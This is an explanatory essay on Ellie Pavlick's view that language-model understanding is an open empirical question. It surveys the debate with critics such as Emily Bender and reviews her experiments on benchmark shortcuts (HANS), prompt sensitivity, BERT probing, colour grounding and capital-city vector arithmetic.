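# Ellie Pavlick's view that language-model understanding is an open empirical question

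## What does Pavlick say about whether language models understand?

Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University who studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent meaning. She rejects both the claim that these models plainly understand language and the claim that they plainly don't, and wants to settle as much of the question as possible through experiments on their internal workings. She is still fairly sure that the models lack something people have in mind when they talk about human understanding.

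### What a language model is, and why its makers can't explain it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network: a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and often train it further to follow instructions. Pavlick explained how this works in a May 2025 Quanta Magazine podcast, *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* Someone who hears "I just saw a school bus drive past my" can guess that "house" or "yard" comes next. An LLM makes the same sort of guess in two steps. It converts the words so far into an internal state, *s*, a long list of numbers. From that state it computes a probability, P(next word | *s*), for every word that could follow. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the words that actually came next in the text get higher probabilities.

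An LLM's state is hard to understand because, unlike a coin's heads or tails, it lies in a space with very many dimensions. Researchers know that similar states give similar predictions, but Pavlick says they don't know the space well enough to predict what a model will do without running it.

Outsiders often find it odd that engineers can't explain a model they built. Pavlick says engineers can explain every line of the code they wrote, but that code only starts a learning process, and nobody can trace the finished model's behaviour back to it. She has compared this to baking. Without knowing any chemistry, a cook may know that a cake needs baking soda and that mashed banana can replace eggs. Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) that a gardener can water a tomato plant and weed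 around it without knowing how it works.

Asking the model doesn't get around the problem. When a user types "why did you say that?", the model produces words that are likely to follow such a question, and nothing in the training Pavlick described forces those words to match what went on inside. (She added that her group had compared models' explanations with their behaviour and found the two more consistent than she expected. She couldn't yet say why.)

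The baking comparison also applies to the common remark that an LLM "only" predicts the next word. Next-word prediction is the recipe. We can know the recipe without knowing what machinery training built to predict well, and Pavlick studies that machinery.

Pavlick has been at Brown since 2018, according to the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2024). As of December 2026, her Brown University staff page, *Ellie Pavlick*, lists her as an associate professor of computer science and of linguistics, an associate chair of computer science, and director of a national research institute on AI assistants. The institute, ARIA, began with a $20 million grant and is starting with assistants for mental health, according to Brown Alumni Magazine (2025). On her own homepage, *Ellie Pavlick*, she says she leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab. Both the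 magazine and her homepage also describe her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is relevant because Google sells language models.

### Fanboys and curmudgeons

Pavlick sorts the common reactions to talking machines into types, as Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in his New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* (February 2026). "Fanboys" believe that LLMs are intelligent, maybe even conscious, and will soon be superintelligent. The article's example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has described AI as literally making sand think. "Curmudgeons" believe that there is nothing there and that only a fool would mistake a parlour trick for a mind. For this group, the article cites the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* calls the models "mathy maths". Pavlick recommends neither attitude and writes that it is OK "to not know."

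Lewis-Kraus takes Pavlick's view as a point about people as well as machines. On his reading, nobody really knows how the models work, and nobody has a clear enough account of human minds, or of the word "intelligence", to compare the models with. The nicknames are jokes that oversimplify both camps. Bender has arguments, and so do the more careful people who think that models understand.

### How good is her case against the curmudgeons?

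The slogan for the dismissive view, "stochastic parrots", comes from the title of a 2021 paper on the harms of language models. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), Bender, who helped coin the phrase, discussed its later history. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. On this view, a model strings together words that tend to go together, and means no more by them than a parrot would.

In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (April 2024), Pavlick had some sympathy with the motive behind the slogan. She said that some people do credit the models with too much intelligence, and that those who worry about this overcorrect by calling the whole thing a sham. She thought this was "a bit of a disservice" because researchers had found something new that deserved close study. That is a fair argument about what to work on, but it doesn't show that the slogan is false. Models that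 only parrot text would also deserve study if they did it in an entirely new way, and a guess about why people hold a view doesn't refute it.

On the Quanta Magazine podcast in 2025, Pavlick responded to the complaint that an LLM can't be thinking because it is just mathematics. She replied that anyone who studies the human mind scientifically expects, almost by definition, to find some model underneath it. If running on mathematics rules out thinking, it also rules out human thinking, and the complaint undermines the whole science of the mind.

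This argument works only if having a mathematical model makes something a computation, which it doesn't. Hurricanes have mathematical models, and nobody concludes that they are computations. Pavlick needs the stronger claim that minds themselves are computational, which she called a fundamental belief, "based on nothing", and a personality trait. She was open to the possibility that a digital computer is the wrong medium for human intelligence, but she knew of no data that convinced her of it. She argued that someone who already accepts that minds are computational will find it hard to explain why a computer couldn't think, and she hadn't heard anyone explain it well.

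Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attacks this premise. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender argues that calling this a conjecture let John McCarthy and his co-applicants avoid supporting it or defining its terms, and proceed from the "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. Pavlick's reply doesn't work against someone who rejects its starting point. It does work against the many people who think of the brain as a kind of computer and still dismiss LLMs as mathematics. But Bender's objection that the assumption is unfounded doesn't show that minds are not computational, so it can't establish that models plainly don't understand.

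The rest of the article is closer to Pavlick's view than the nicknames suggest. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" lumps together protein-shape predictors, chess programs, transcription software and LLMs, which creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She thinks human "intelligence" is too poorly defined to be the basis for a definition of artificial intelligence. She also objects that researchers have used large collections of test questions as a proxy for general ability and made unsupported claims about "natural language understanding". Pavlick could agree with most of that. She told Brown Alumni Magazine that no one knows what words like "understanding" mean. But they disagree about what to do. Bender declines to define AI and studies how people use the idea, whereas Pavlick wants to break the vague terms into narrower ones that experiments can test.

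Bender also answers a cruder version of the "just math" reply. People often ask her whether humans aren't stochastic parrots too, and in lecture slides she calls the question inherently dehumanising, because the person asking takes their own agency for granted and doubts everybody else's (Bender, 2024). Pavlick, however, never suggests that people merely repeat patterns, and she said in the podcast that tracing a poem to the firing of neurons wouldn't make the poem any less valuable.

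Another of Bender's objections is harder to answer with the "just math" reply. In slides from a February lecture, Bender (2026) objects that nobody has shown LLMs to be like people, "with internal lives, relationships, and full personhood". Pavlick's argument doesn't address this objection, because it only removes one bad reason for denying that LLMs understand and gives no reason to think they do.

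Pavlick still has support here from Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025). In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, they argue that people who call LLMs "just next-token predictors" (a token is a word or a piece of one) must give a further justification before the label counts against a model. That fits the point about recipes, because the label describes how engineers trained the model, while the dispute is about what the training produced.

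### How good is her case against the fanboys?

Early in her career, Pavlick worked on research showing that models passed tests of language ability by using heuristics, shortcuts that give right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure. She told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that this work was foundational for her, that it taught her not to "declare victory too soon", and that she stays suspicious even of evaluations she designed carefully herself. She said then that models were not at human level and that the way they solved problems was less intelligent than it seemed. She was speaking of much weaker models than today's. Her claim about their level has become outdated faster than her claim about their methods, because a better score doesn't show how a model got it.

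Pavlick gave Jibilian an example in *The Researcher Asking, ‘How Does AI Think?’* Suppose someone asks a model how many pieces of fruit three apples and two bananas make. The model might output "five" because it added three and two, or because the last sentence it saw with "apples" in it also had "five" in it. An observer can't tell which happened from the answer alone. This is a good argument against trusting a single right answer. It is weaker against a long run of right answers to unfamiliar problems, which a coincidence like this is unlikely to explain, though subtler shortcuts might. In any case, the example shows only that passing a test doesn't prove understanding, and it doesn't show that understanding is absent.

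Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, makes the boldest serious case for the other side in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022). He rejects the charge that machine learning is "just statistics", arguing that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". On this view, if no observation could separate real understanding from the statistical kind, the difference has no scientific content. He adds that one being can know another's interior only through interaction.

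Pavlick has a decent answer to this, though she hasn't addressed it to him. Like him, she wants claims that evidence can refute. But besides interacting with an LLM, researchers can read its internal numbers, change them, and see how the output changes. Two models could therefore give identical answers in conversation and still differ internally in ways an experiment would detect, so a claim about understanding can be falsifiable without being about conversation.

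Those who say that language models understand have since made bigger claims and found better evidence. The philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from machine learning theory and linguistics, now say that LLMs already have human-level intelligence, as Leiter Reports noted in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Beckmann and Queloz (2025) are harder for Pavlick to answer because, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they rely on the kind of evidence she asks for. They draw on interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings, and argue that its findings make the view that models merely imitate understanding "increasingly untenable". They add that the findings do this only when combined with a theory of what understanding is, and they offer one with three levels.

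Warnings about shortcuts on tests do little to weaken that case, since it doesn't rest on test scores. Beckmann and Queloz differ from Pavlick largely in their willingness to use the word "understanding". She told Quanta Magazine that once there is a precise account of the behaviour, whether to call it "meaning" is "kind of moot". Her university has been less cautious. In April 2026, she co-authored a study in which models' internal states separated improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy. The headline of the press release, Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), went on to answer that "on a basic level, they do".

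### What she does believe

The host of the 2025 Quanta Magazine podcast asked how anyone could tell what the models understand. Pavlick said that she hadn't picked a side, but that she was "quite sure" the models are not humanlike in the "intangibles" people are thinking of when they ask about meaning and understanding. "I don't think they have it," she said, adding that the hard part is how intangible it is.

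Pavlick wouldn't give a yes or no on whether the models are thinking, but she said they are on some aspects of what it means to think. She regards "knowing" and "understanding" as shorthand for a collection of things, such as making correct predictions, drawing inferences and behaving consistently across many situations. Experimenters can check each of those. But the collection might also include being human, in which case every machine would fail by definition and we would learn nothing about the machine from its failure.

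So her "not knowing" is narrower than it first seems. Pavlick thinks that present models lack the intangible part of understanding, whatever that is, but she sees no barrier in principle to a computer having it. Her stated aim, on her homepage, is to build models that understand language the way humans do. She declines to give a single verdict on whether models understand because the word "understanding" covers so many things.

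It is hard to be quite sure that a model lacks something nobody can define, and Pavlick offered no experiment to support the claim. It reads best as an intuition, much like her belief that minds are computational, and as evidence it deserves about the same weight as that belief. She advises asking why it matters whether a model understands. She said that someone with a practical job for a model may find that it understands well enough in many cases, while someone asking for a deeper, existential reason will probably find that it doesn't.

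## How can this be an empirical question if nobody agrees what understanding is?

In Brain Inspired's 2023 podcast episode *BI 163 Ellie Pavlick*, Pavlick acknowledged that asking whether a model can learn meaning from text alone presupposes a definition of meaning, and that none of the many definitions is the official one. Under some definitions the answer is definitely yes, under some definitely no, and under others it depends.

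In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) discusses theories that seem to fit each of these answers. Some critics of LLMs hold that people mean things by their words only because they intend to communicate. A model that just predicts the next word has no such intention, so on this view the answer is no. Other philosophers hold that a name refers to something through a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who encountered it. Pavlick's example is her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers who never met Jean can now refer to her because they got the name from someone who did. On this view, a model that reads what people wrote belongs to the chain as much as anyone does, so the answer is yes. According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts, especially in inference. The answer then depends on which concepts a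 model has and how they connect, which researchers might be able to find out by experiment.

Pavlick doesn't choose between these theories in the article. She suggests dropping the loaded word "understanding" and testing a precise account of the behaviour instead. For example, researchers can test whether a model contains one internal item that consistently corresponds to the word "apple" and affects what the model writes, though nobody can test whether the model "really" knows what an apple is.

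### The argument for looking inside

*Symbols and grounding* asks whether LLMs can serve as scientific models of how adult humans understand language, which is a narrower question than whether LLMs understand. Pavlick uses a distinction common in cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying ability. She argues that whether an LLM is a good model of human understanding depends on its competence, meaning the representations and processes it uses. Performance alone reveals little about these, because a system can succeed or fail for many different reasons. She calls the debate "anybody's game", since nobody can say whether an LLM's processing resembles ours until researchers have studied its internals.

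Pavlick argues against critics who rule LLMs out in advance because the models supposedly lack symbolic structure (reusable parts that combine by rules) or grounding (a connection from words to something outside language). She deliberately defends what she considers the minority opinion among people who work on these questions.

An obvious objection is that we decide other people understand us without examining their brains. Pavlick accepts that she is setting a higher bar for LLMs and says this is the point, because a model of the mind that nobody can see into explains very little. That is a good reason for the higher bar when the question is whether LLMs model human understanding, but not when it is whether they understand. A good computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything, and an LLM might likewise model human understanding well without understanding anything, or understand things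 in a way unlike ours.

For the ordinary question, there is a better reason to look inside an LLM. It was trained on a vast amount of text, some of it much like the test questions, so a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding in an LLM than in a person. People's written answers can mislead too. Pavlick told Brain Inspired that she finds it hard to tell from students' writing whether they understand what they are saying, and that she switched to oral exams before ChatGPT existed.

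### What a good score can hide

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, got 84% right on a standard test called MNLI. The researchers suspected it was using shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first.

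"The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", and the shortcut gives the right answer. It doesn't follow from "The actor was paid by the judge", but all its words are still there, so the shortcut wrongly gives the same answer.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of them. The four models they tested were nearly perfect on the pairs where a shortcut gives the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% on the others, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and the object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The online workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so they probably weren't using the shortcuts.

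The training data explain a lot of this. MNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so relying on the shortcut caused few errors in training. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, the models generally did very well on HANS, though one that ignores word order still failed on some kinds of sentence pairs.

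BERT's low score on the swapped pairs is misleading too, because BERT probably had the information it needed to get them right. Earlier research had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Training on MNLI probably hadn't taught it to use that information on the swapped pairs.

Pavlick nevertheless overstates her case when she writes that examples of success and failure "tell us little". HANS is a purely behavioural test, and researchers learned a lot from it because they designed it so that two explanations of the same high score predicted different answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recommend controlled experiments like this alongside interventions on a model's internals.

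In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) examined whether models use written instructions as people do. They wrote more than 30 prompts for the inference task. Some were sensible, such as one asking whether we are justified in saying the second sentence. Others gave instructions for a different task or contained an irrelevant remark about cooking. T0++, a model trained on many tasks with written instructions, scored 78% with one sensible prompt and 78% with a prompt asking whether the sentence was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar prompt would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the prompt was an irrelevant complaint about Middle English.

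Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring that well after such a prompt. But people given a pointless instruction may well guess what the tester wants, so the contrast with humans is less certain than the models' scores. The prompts did affect the models, which did much worse when the prompt contained no added words.

Both studies are about old models. Even in 2021, T0++ was more sensitive to the meaning of its prompts than the other models. When the models were given no examples, it was the only one whose scores differed significantly between sensible prompts and every kind of bad one. Webson and Pavlick also reported that in preliminary experiments their models did "reasonably well" on HANS without training for it. By 2026, according to Millière and Buckner, the leading LLMs had matched or passed human scores on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and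 programming. Today's assistants also follow long, detailed instructions, which would be hard to explain if they treated prompts as the 2021 models did. The old scores are now weak evidence of what LLMs can do, though Millière and Buckner note that superficial changes to the wording of a task can still make a model's performance collapse.

Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation can match its behaviour and still be wrong about the cause. A model that used the word-overlap shortcut could generate explanations that cite the grammar of the sentences, and these would fit its answers on most ordinary pairs. Pavlick told Quanta Magazine that people can't report how their brains work either, though for different reasons.

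### Why she wants fewer benchmarks

Interviewed by Potts and Alic (2022) in *Podcast episode*, Pavlick said she would be fine with the field being done for a while with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to score and compare models. She credited them with much of the field's progress and thought they still served people who just want a good question-answering system. But she didn't think they were the way to language understanding, which she called "inherently theory-dependent". Her lab tries to work more like a natural science, testing a particular hypothesis on a particular model. It finds that a model is consistent with some theory of understanding by stated criteria, rather than that one model beats another.

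She used HANS to explain why test data should be used only for a short time. It provided clear evidence at first, but a high score meant less once people began training models on similar examples. She worried that a model might learn a separate routine for artificial sentences and keep using its shortcuts on natural ones.

Benchmarks also assume that each question has one right answer. But people disagree about whether a picture that shows a barbecue therefore shows a machine, and each can explain their answer. Pavlick told Potts and Alic that if people agreed only 30% of the time on questions like this, a model that scored 30% by guessing at random wouldn't be performing like a human.

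Testing hypotheses has its own dangers. Researchers who design new tests for each model can't easily track progress, and they may find what they hoped to find. Pavlick raised the second worry about her early work on BERT, which she described as exploratory. The results looked the way her group wanted, and she later wondered whether that was a coincidence.

### What it takes to have the concept of a noun

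In the same interview with Potts and Alic, Pavlick described what she would want to see before saying that a model has a concept. For the concept of a noun, she asked for four things:

1. The model behaves correctly, treating nouns as nouns.
2. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal numbers, can tell that a word is a noun.
3. The same probe works for all nouns, so the part of the network that marks "cat" as a noun in one sentence also marks "dog" as a noun in another.
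4. Removing that part changes the output, because the model no longer treats the word as a noun.

Correct behaviour isn't enough to show that a model has a concept, because the behaviour might come from a shortcut. A probe might also find information that the model never uses. For example, the model could encode that a word is a noun but still produce its output because the word has a capital letter. Researchers test whether the model uses the concept by removing the part of the network that represents it. And if a different part of the network handled each noun, the model would have something like a list of words rather than a general concept of a noun.

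In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned similar requirements into four tests, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as mental causes. They tested five image models, not language models, on artificial pictures. Each picture had one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and either a clean or a fuzzy edge. Each of the 18 possible combinations had a made-up name, such as "dax" or "blick".

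The models passed three of the tests. When the researchers changed only a feature that distinguished two names, the models' answers changed as they should. The same probe could detect a feature, such as a horizontal layout, in pictures with different names. The researchers could also delete one feature from a model's representation while leaving the others intact.

The fourth test was about causes. If a model names a picture by using its features, deleting one of those features should reduce its naming to chance. The results didn't meet that standard. Lovering and Pavlick left open whether the models or the tools were at fault. Their method deletes only information that a simple linear classifier can read, and they mostly applied it to the network's final output rather than to earlier layers. They thought better tools might bring the results up to the standard. That may be right, but a researcher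 who expects to find concepts can always blame the tools, so a failed test of this kind is weak evidence until someone has shown that the tools work.

Lovering and Pavlick say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's criteria, so the three passes don't prove that the criteria are met. Their composite concepts are also just bundles of features, and the tests don't cover cases where order matters, as in "the dog bit the man".

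### Does understanding need experience?

Potts asked Pavlick whether there would be anything more to understanding if a system passed very hard behavioural tests and also had the right causal model inside. She said she didn't know, but that "the empiricist in me says no". The only extra ingredient she could think of was some kind of soul. Her demanding standard would require scientists to have a complete causal model of what humans do and to show that a neural network does the same. She expected long arguments about what counts, like those over whether crows have a concept of negation.

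She also accepted that, on her view, a model trained on detailed digital records of odours could learn to smell without a nose. She answered the objection that smelling involves an experience by saying that we can't verify that experience in each other either.

Some philosophers think that at least some kinds of understanding require experience. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), cite Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter may use the word perfectly well, but her mother means that she hasn't been in love.

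Pavlick's reply doesn't answer this objection. Even if we can't verify other people's experiences, experience could still be part of understanding. Other people's bodies and brains are also like ours, which gives us a reason to think they have experiences, and that reason doesn't apply to LLMs. Experience doesn't have to involve a soul, either. Someone can hold that it is an entirely physical process and that LLMs don't have it.

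Chen and colleagues suggest a way to keep most of Pavlick's view. Perhaps people need to experience love to build the right internal model of it, but the understanding lies in the model, not the feeling. If so, researchers would be right to look for the model. Chen and colleagues add that nobody has a widely accepted way to measure experience, so the objection is as hard to confirm as to refute.

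Her answer depends heavily on her belief that minds are computational, which she has called a "personality trait". If that belief is true, a machine with the same causal structure as a person would have everything that makes up a person's mind. Otherwise, a machine could pass all her tests and still lack something that people have. Her experiments can't show whether the belief is true, because they would give the same results either way.

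### Can an experiment choose a definition?

Chen and colleagues describe two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other calculates *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. This formula ignores air resistance, and the program gets 76%. People who agree on every fact about the two programs can still disagree about which one understands falling objects better, because some think understanding consists in test performance and others think it consists in having the right internal structure. The first group will choose the program with the table, and the second will choose the one with the formula.

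So Pavlick's decision to look inside the models is partly a choice of definition. Someone who agrees with Wittgenstein that the meaning of a word is its use can say that understanding a word means using it properly in enough situations, whatever goes on inside. Pavlick herself told Quanta Magazine that tying meaning to concepts is a theoretical commitment that not everyone makes. Other definitions settle the question for LLMs before any experiment. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025), for example, assumes that deep understanding is human-like "by definition".

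The same problem arises within her tests for concepts. Millière and Buckner set out two similar conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. They argue that this isn't enough, because a representation can also be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. It might mean "fly" and be mistaken about the bees, or it might mean "fly or bee" and never be mistaken. We can't tell which from a record of when the state occurs. We also need a theory of what the state is for, perhaps based on the frog's evolution or, for an LLM, on its training. Similarly, if a model's "noun" part also responded to a few adjectives, somebody would have to decide whether the model had a faulty concept of a noun or a good concept of something else.

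Pavlick accepts much of this. She told Potts and Alic that once researchers have shown a model to be consistent with a theory of understanding, it is up to them or other people to decide which theory they care about. Her experiments can therefore show only whether a model understands according to a particular theory. That is less than most people want when they ask whether LLMs understand, but it forces defenders of each theory to say what they expect to find inside a model.

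Steve Strogatz, co-host of the Quanta Magazine podcast, wondered whether philosophical questions always become scientific ones in time. His example was how living things differ from non-living ones, which began to look like a question about molecules after Watson and Crick. Biologists made that progress without first agreeing on a definition of life. The parts of understanding that Pavlick can test may also become scientific questions, but experience will probably take longer because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

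## What have the experiments found inside the models?

Pavlick's best-known experiments are about grammar, words for colours and directions, and facts such as capital cities, and they provide different kinds of evidence. In the grammar study, she and her colleagues read a model's internal state without changing it. In the colour study, they didn't look inside the model. The capital-city study was the only one in which they changed the model's internal state and checked whether its output changed too.

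### Grammar in BERT

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. It labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, then worked out the phrases, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for these steps in BERT, the model that got 0% on the swapped sentences in HANS. BERT processes text in layers (24 in the larger version), each revising the numbers it gets from the layer below.

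The researchers froze BERT's weights, so that it couldn't adapt to the test, and trained probes to read off eight kinds of label. A probe saw only BERT's numbers for the words it had to label, so anything it picked up about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. To find out where a label became readable, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from layer ℓ is

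Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1),

where Score(ℓ) is the score of a probe that can use every layer up to ℓ. They also gave a probe all the layers at once and recorded which ones it relied on most.

By both measures, the labels appeared on average in roughly the order of the old pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. But BERT often departed from this order. With "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers labelled Toronto a city. Once the probes had identified Toronto as the thing that got "smoked", they changed its label to organisation, which is correct because Toronto here is a sports team.

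Nobody removed the information about the verb to see whether BERT would still represent Toronto as a city, so we don't know that interpreting the verb caused that representation to change. Tenney and colleagues call their work exploratory and warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it, a caution Pavlick has since repeated. The order in which the labels emerge may also partly reflect how hard they are. The probes got 89% of parts of speech right before BERT had processed any context, whereas nobody can tell what "she" refers to without looking at other words. Harder labels would need more layers even if BERT didn't work in steps. So the study shows that BERT contains a lot of grammatical information, and roughly where, but "rediscovers the pipeline" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The 85% figure from the 2026 Brown study of improbable and impossible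 events has the same limitation.

### The octopus and the colour chart

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language, and text contains only the expressions.

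In their example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each will reply, though it has never seen the islands. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk quite well, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

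A modern chatbot would give plenty of advice about bears, because people have written a lot about them. That weakens the example as a prediction of what such systems can do, but not the argument, since Bender and Koller can say that the reader supplies the meaning of the advice.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, accept that text-only models have no chance to connect words to the world. They ask how much a model still has to learn after it has learned from text. If you're lost in the woods and someone points north, you immediately know where south is. If they point the wrong way, you'll also be wrong about south, in a predictable direction, because you know how the two relate. Text might teach a model all the relations within a set of words, so that it would need only a few examples to connect the whole set to something else.

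To test this with colours, they used 367 colour names and their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. Red is (255, 0, 0). A prompt gave the codes and names of six basic colours and 57 shades close to one of those six, such as red. The model then had to name a code from another part of the colour range, such as a shade of blue.

Web pages are full of colour charts, so a model could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore treated the codes as points in a three-dimensional space and rotated all the points together, so that each name got a new code. They used turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. As an illustration, one possible quarter turn changes (*r*, *g*, *b*) into (255 − *g*, *r*, *b*):

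| Name | Normal code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| red | (255, 0, 0) | (255, 255, 0) |
| orange | (255, 165, 0) | (90, 255, 0) |
| blue | (0, 0, 255) | (255, 0, 255) |
| navy blue | (0, 0, 128) | (255, 0, 128) |

In an ordinary chart, (255, 0, 128) is a bright pink, so a model relying on memorised codes would get it wrong. But the distances between colours haven't changed. Navy blue is still 127 units from blue, and orange is still 165 units from red. A model that knows how colours relate could use the examples to work out the new chart. As another control, the researchers shuffled the names at random, which destroyed the relations as well.

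GPT-3, the largest model tested, got 23% right with the normal codes, 21% with the rotated ones and 11% with the shuffled ones. (The paper's discussion mentions over 40% for colours, but its results table gives 23%.) The four smaller models never got above 11%, even with the normal codes. GPT-3's mistakes were often close to the right colour. Its answers were 96 units away on average, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random. The results for directions were similar. After seeing some directions marked on small grids of text, GPT-3 correctly named the ones it hadn't seen 30% of the time on normal grids, 29% on rotated ones and 8% on shuffled ones. Guessing among the eight directions would have scored 13%.

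*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the rotated result is very hard to explain with a look-up table. That seems right, but a model could also have got its answers by copying names from the prompt. The scoring was lenient enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". Since every prompt included the six basic colours, a model could have found the nearest labelled code and repeated its name, answering "blue" for many of the blues. This would work as well in the rotated chart as in the normal one, and would require no knowledge of colour words from text. Patel and Pavlick report that when only the exact name counted, scores fell but the pattern stayed the same. This is some evidence against the copying explanation, because a model can't copy a name that isn't in the prompt.

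So GPT-3 probably learned something from text about how colours relate to each other. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) goes further, claiming the result suggests that the geometry of the model's representations may nearly match that of RGB space. But Patel and Pavlick only inferred that geometry from GPT-3's answers, and 23% is weak evidence for a near match. The study also doesn't show whether GPT-3 perceives colour, since the model received each colour only as three numbers, which are more text. Bender and Koller could reply that the model merely learned to match one set of symbols with another, and that the researchers had to supply the matching examples anyway. Patel and Pavlick, however, frame their study as a test of whether a model's conceptual structure reflects the world's, and for that question it matters that they supplied only a few examples.

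*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, 2022), a later study from Brown, used real images. It passed a vision model's representations of pictures to a text-only language model through one linear projection. Training changed only the projection, yet the combined system performed competitively. A linear projection can do little more than stretch, rotate and combine the numbers it receives, so most of the structure must already have been in both models. This is better evidence than the colour chart that text and vision lead to similar representations, but it doesn't show that the language model had any connection to images before the projection was trained.

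### A vector that finds capital cities

A model could store "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "Beijing is the capital of China" as unrelated facts. Or it could have a general operation for getting from a country to its capital. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for such an operation, mainly in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. This is what they did:

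1. They gave the model an example question and answer about the capital of France, then asked for the capital of Poland.
2. After each layer, they converted the model's internal state into its current best guess for the next word. In the middle layers the guess was "Poland". At layer 19 it suddenly became "Warsaw".
3. They traced the change to the layer's feed-forward network, a component that adds a list of numbers, or vector, to the state. If the state is *x* and the vector is *o*, the new state is *x* + *o*. They saved *o*.
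4. They gave the model a nonsense text, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is "China", and nothing in the text hints at capitals.
5. They put the saved vector in place of the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers. The model's top guess became "Beijing".

The vector came from a question about Poland, so it can't simply have meant "Warsaw". It works if the step from Poland to Warsaw is about the same as the step from China to Beijing:

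Warsaw − Poland ≈ Beijing − China.

Researchers had found regularities like this in word2vec, a system that gives each word a fixed vector. It was surprising that a far more complicated model sometimes uses the same method.

When Pavlick briefly describes this work in interviews, she leaves out how often the method fails. Across countries, the saved vector raised the right capital from about the 10th most likely word to about the 3rd, but made it the most likely only 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect, and sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Similar vectors made the right word the most likely 53.5% of the time for capitalising a word, but only 7.8% for putting a verb in the past tense. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had never firmly learned some of the capitals, which would explain part of the failure rate. In GPT-J,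 a larger model, capitalisation worked well but the effect on capital cities was weak.

The method also seems to be limited to one-to-one relations. A country usually has one capital, but several countries can share an official language, and the researchers didn't find the same pattern when they asked about languages. The model must answer those questions in some other way.

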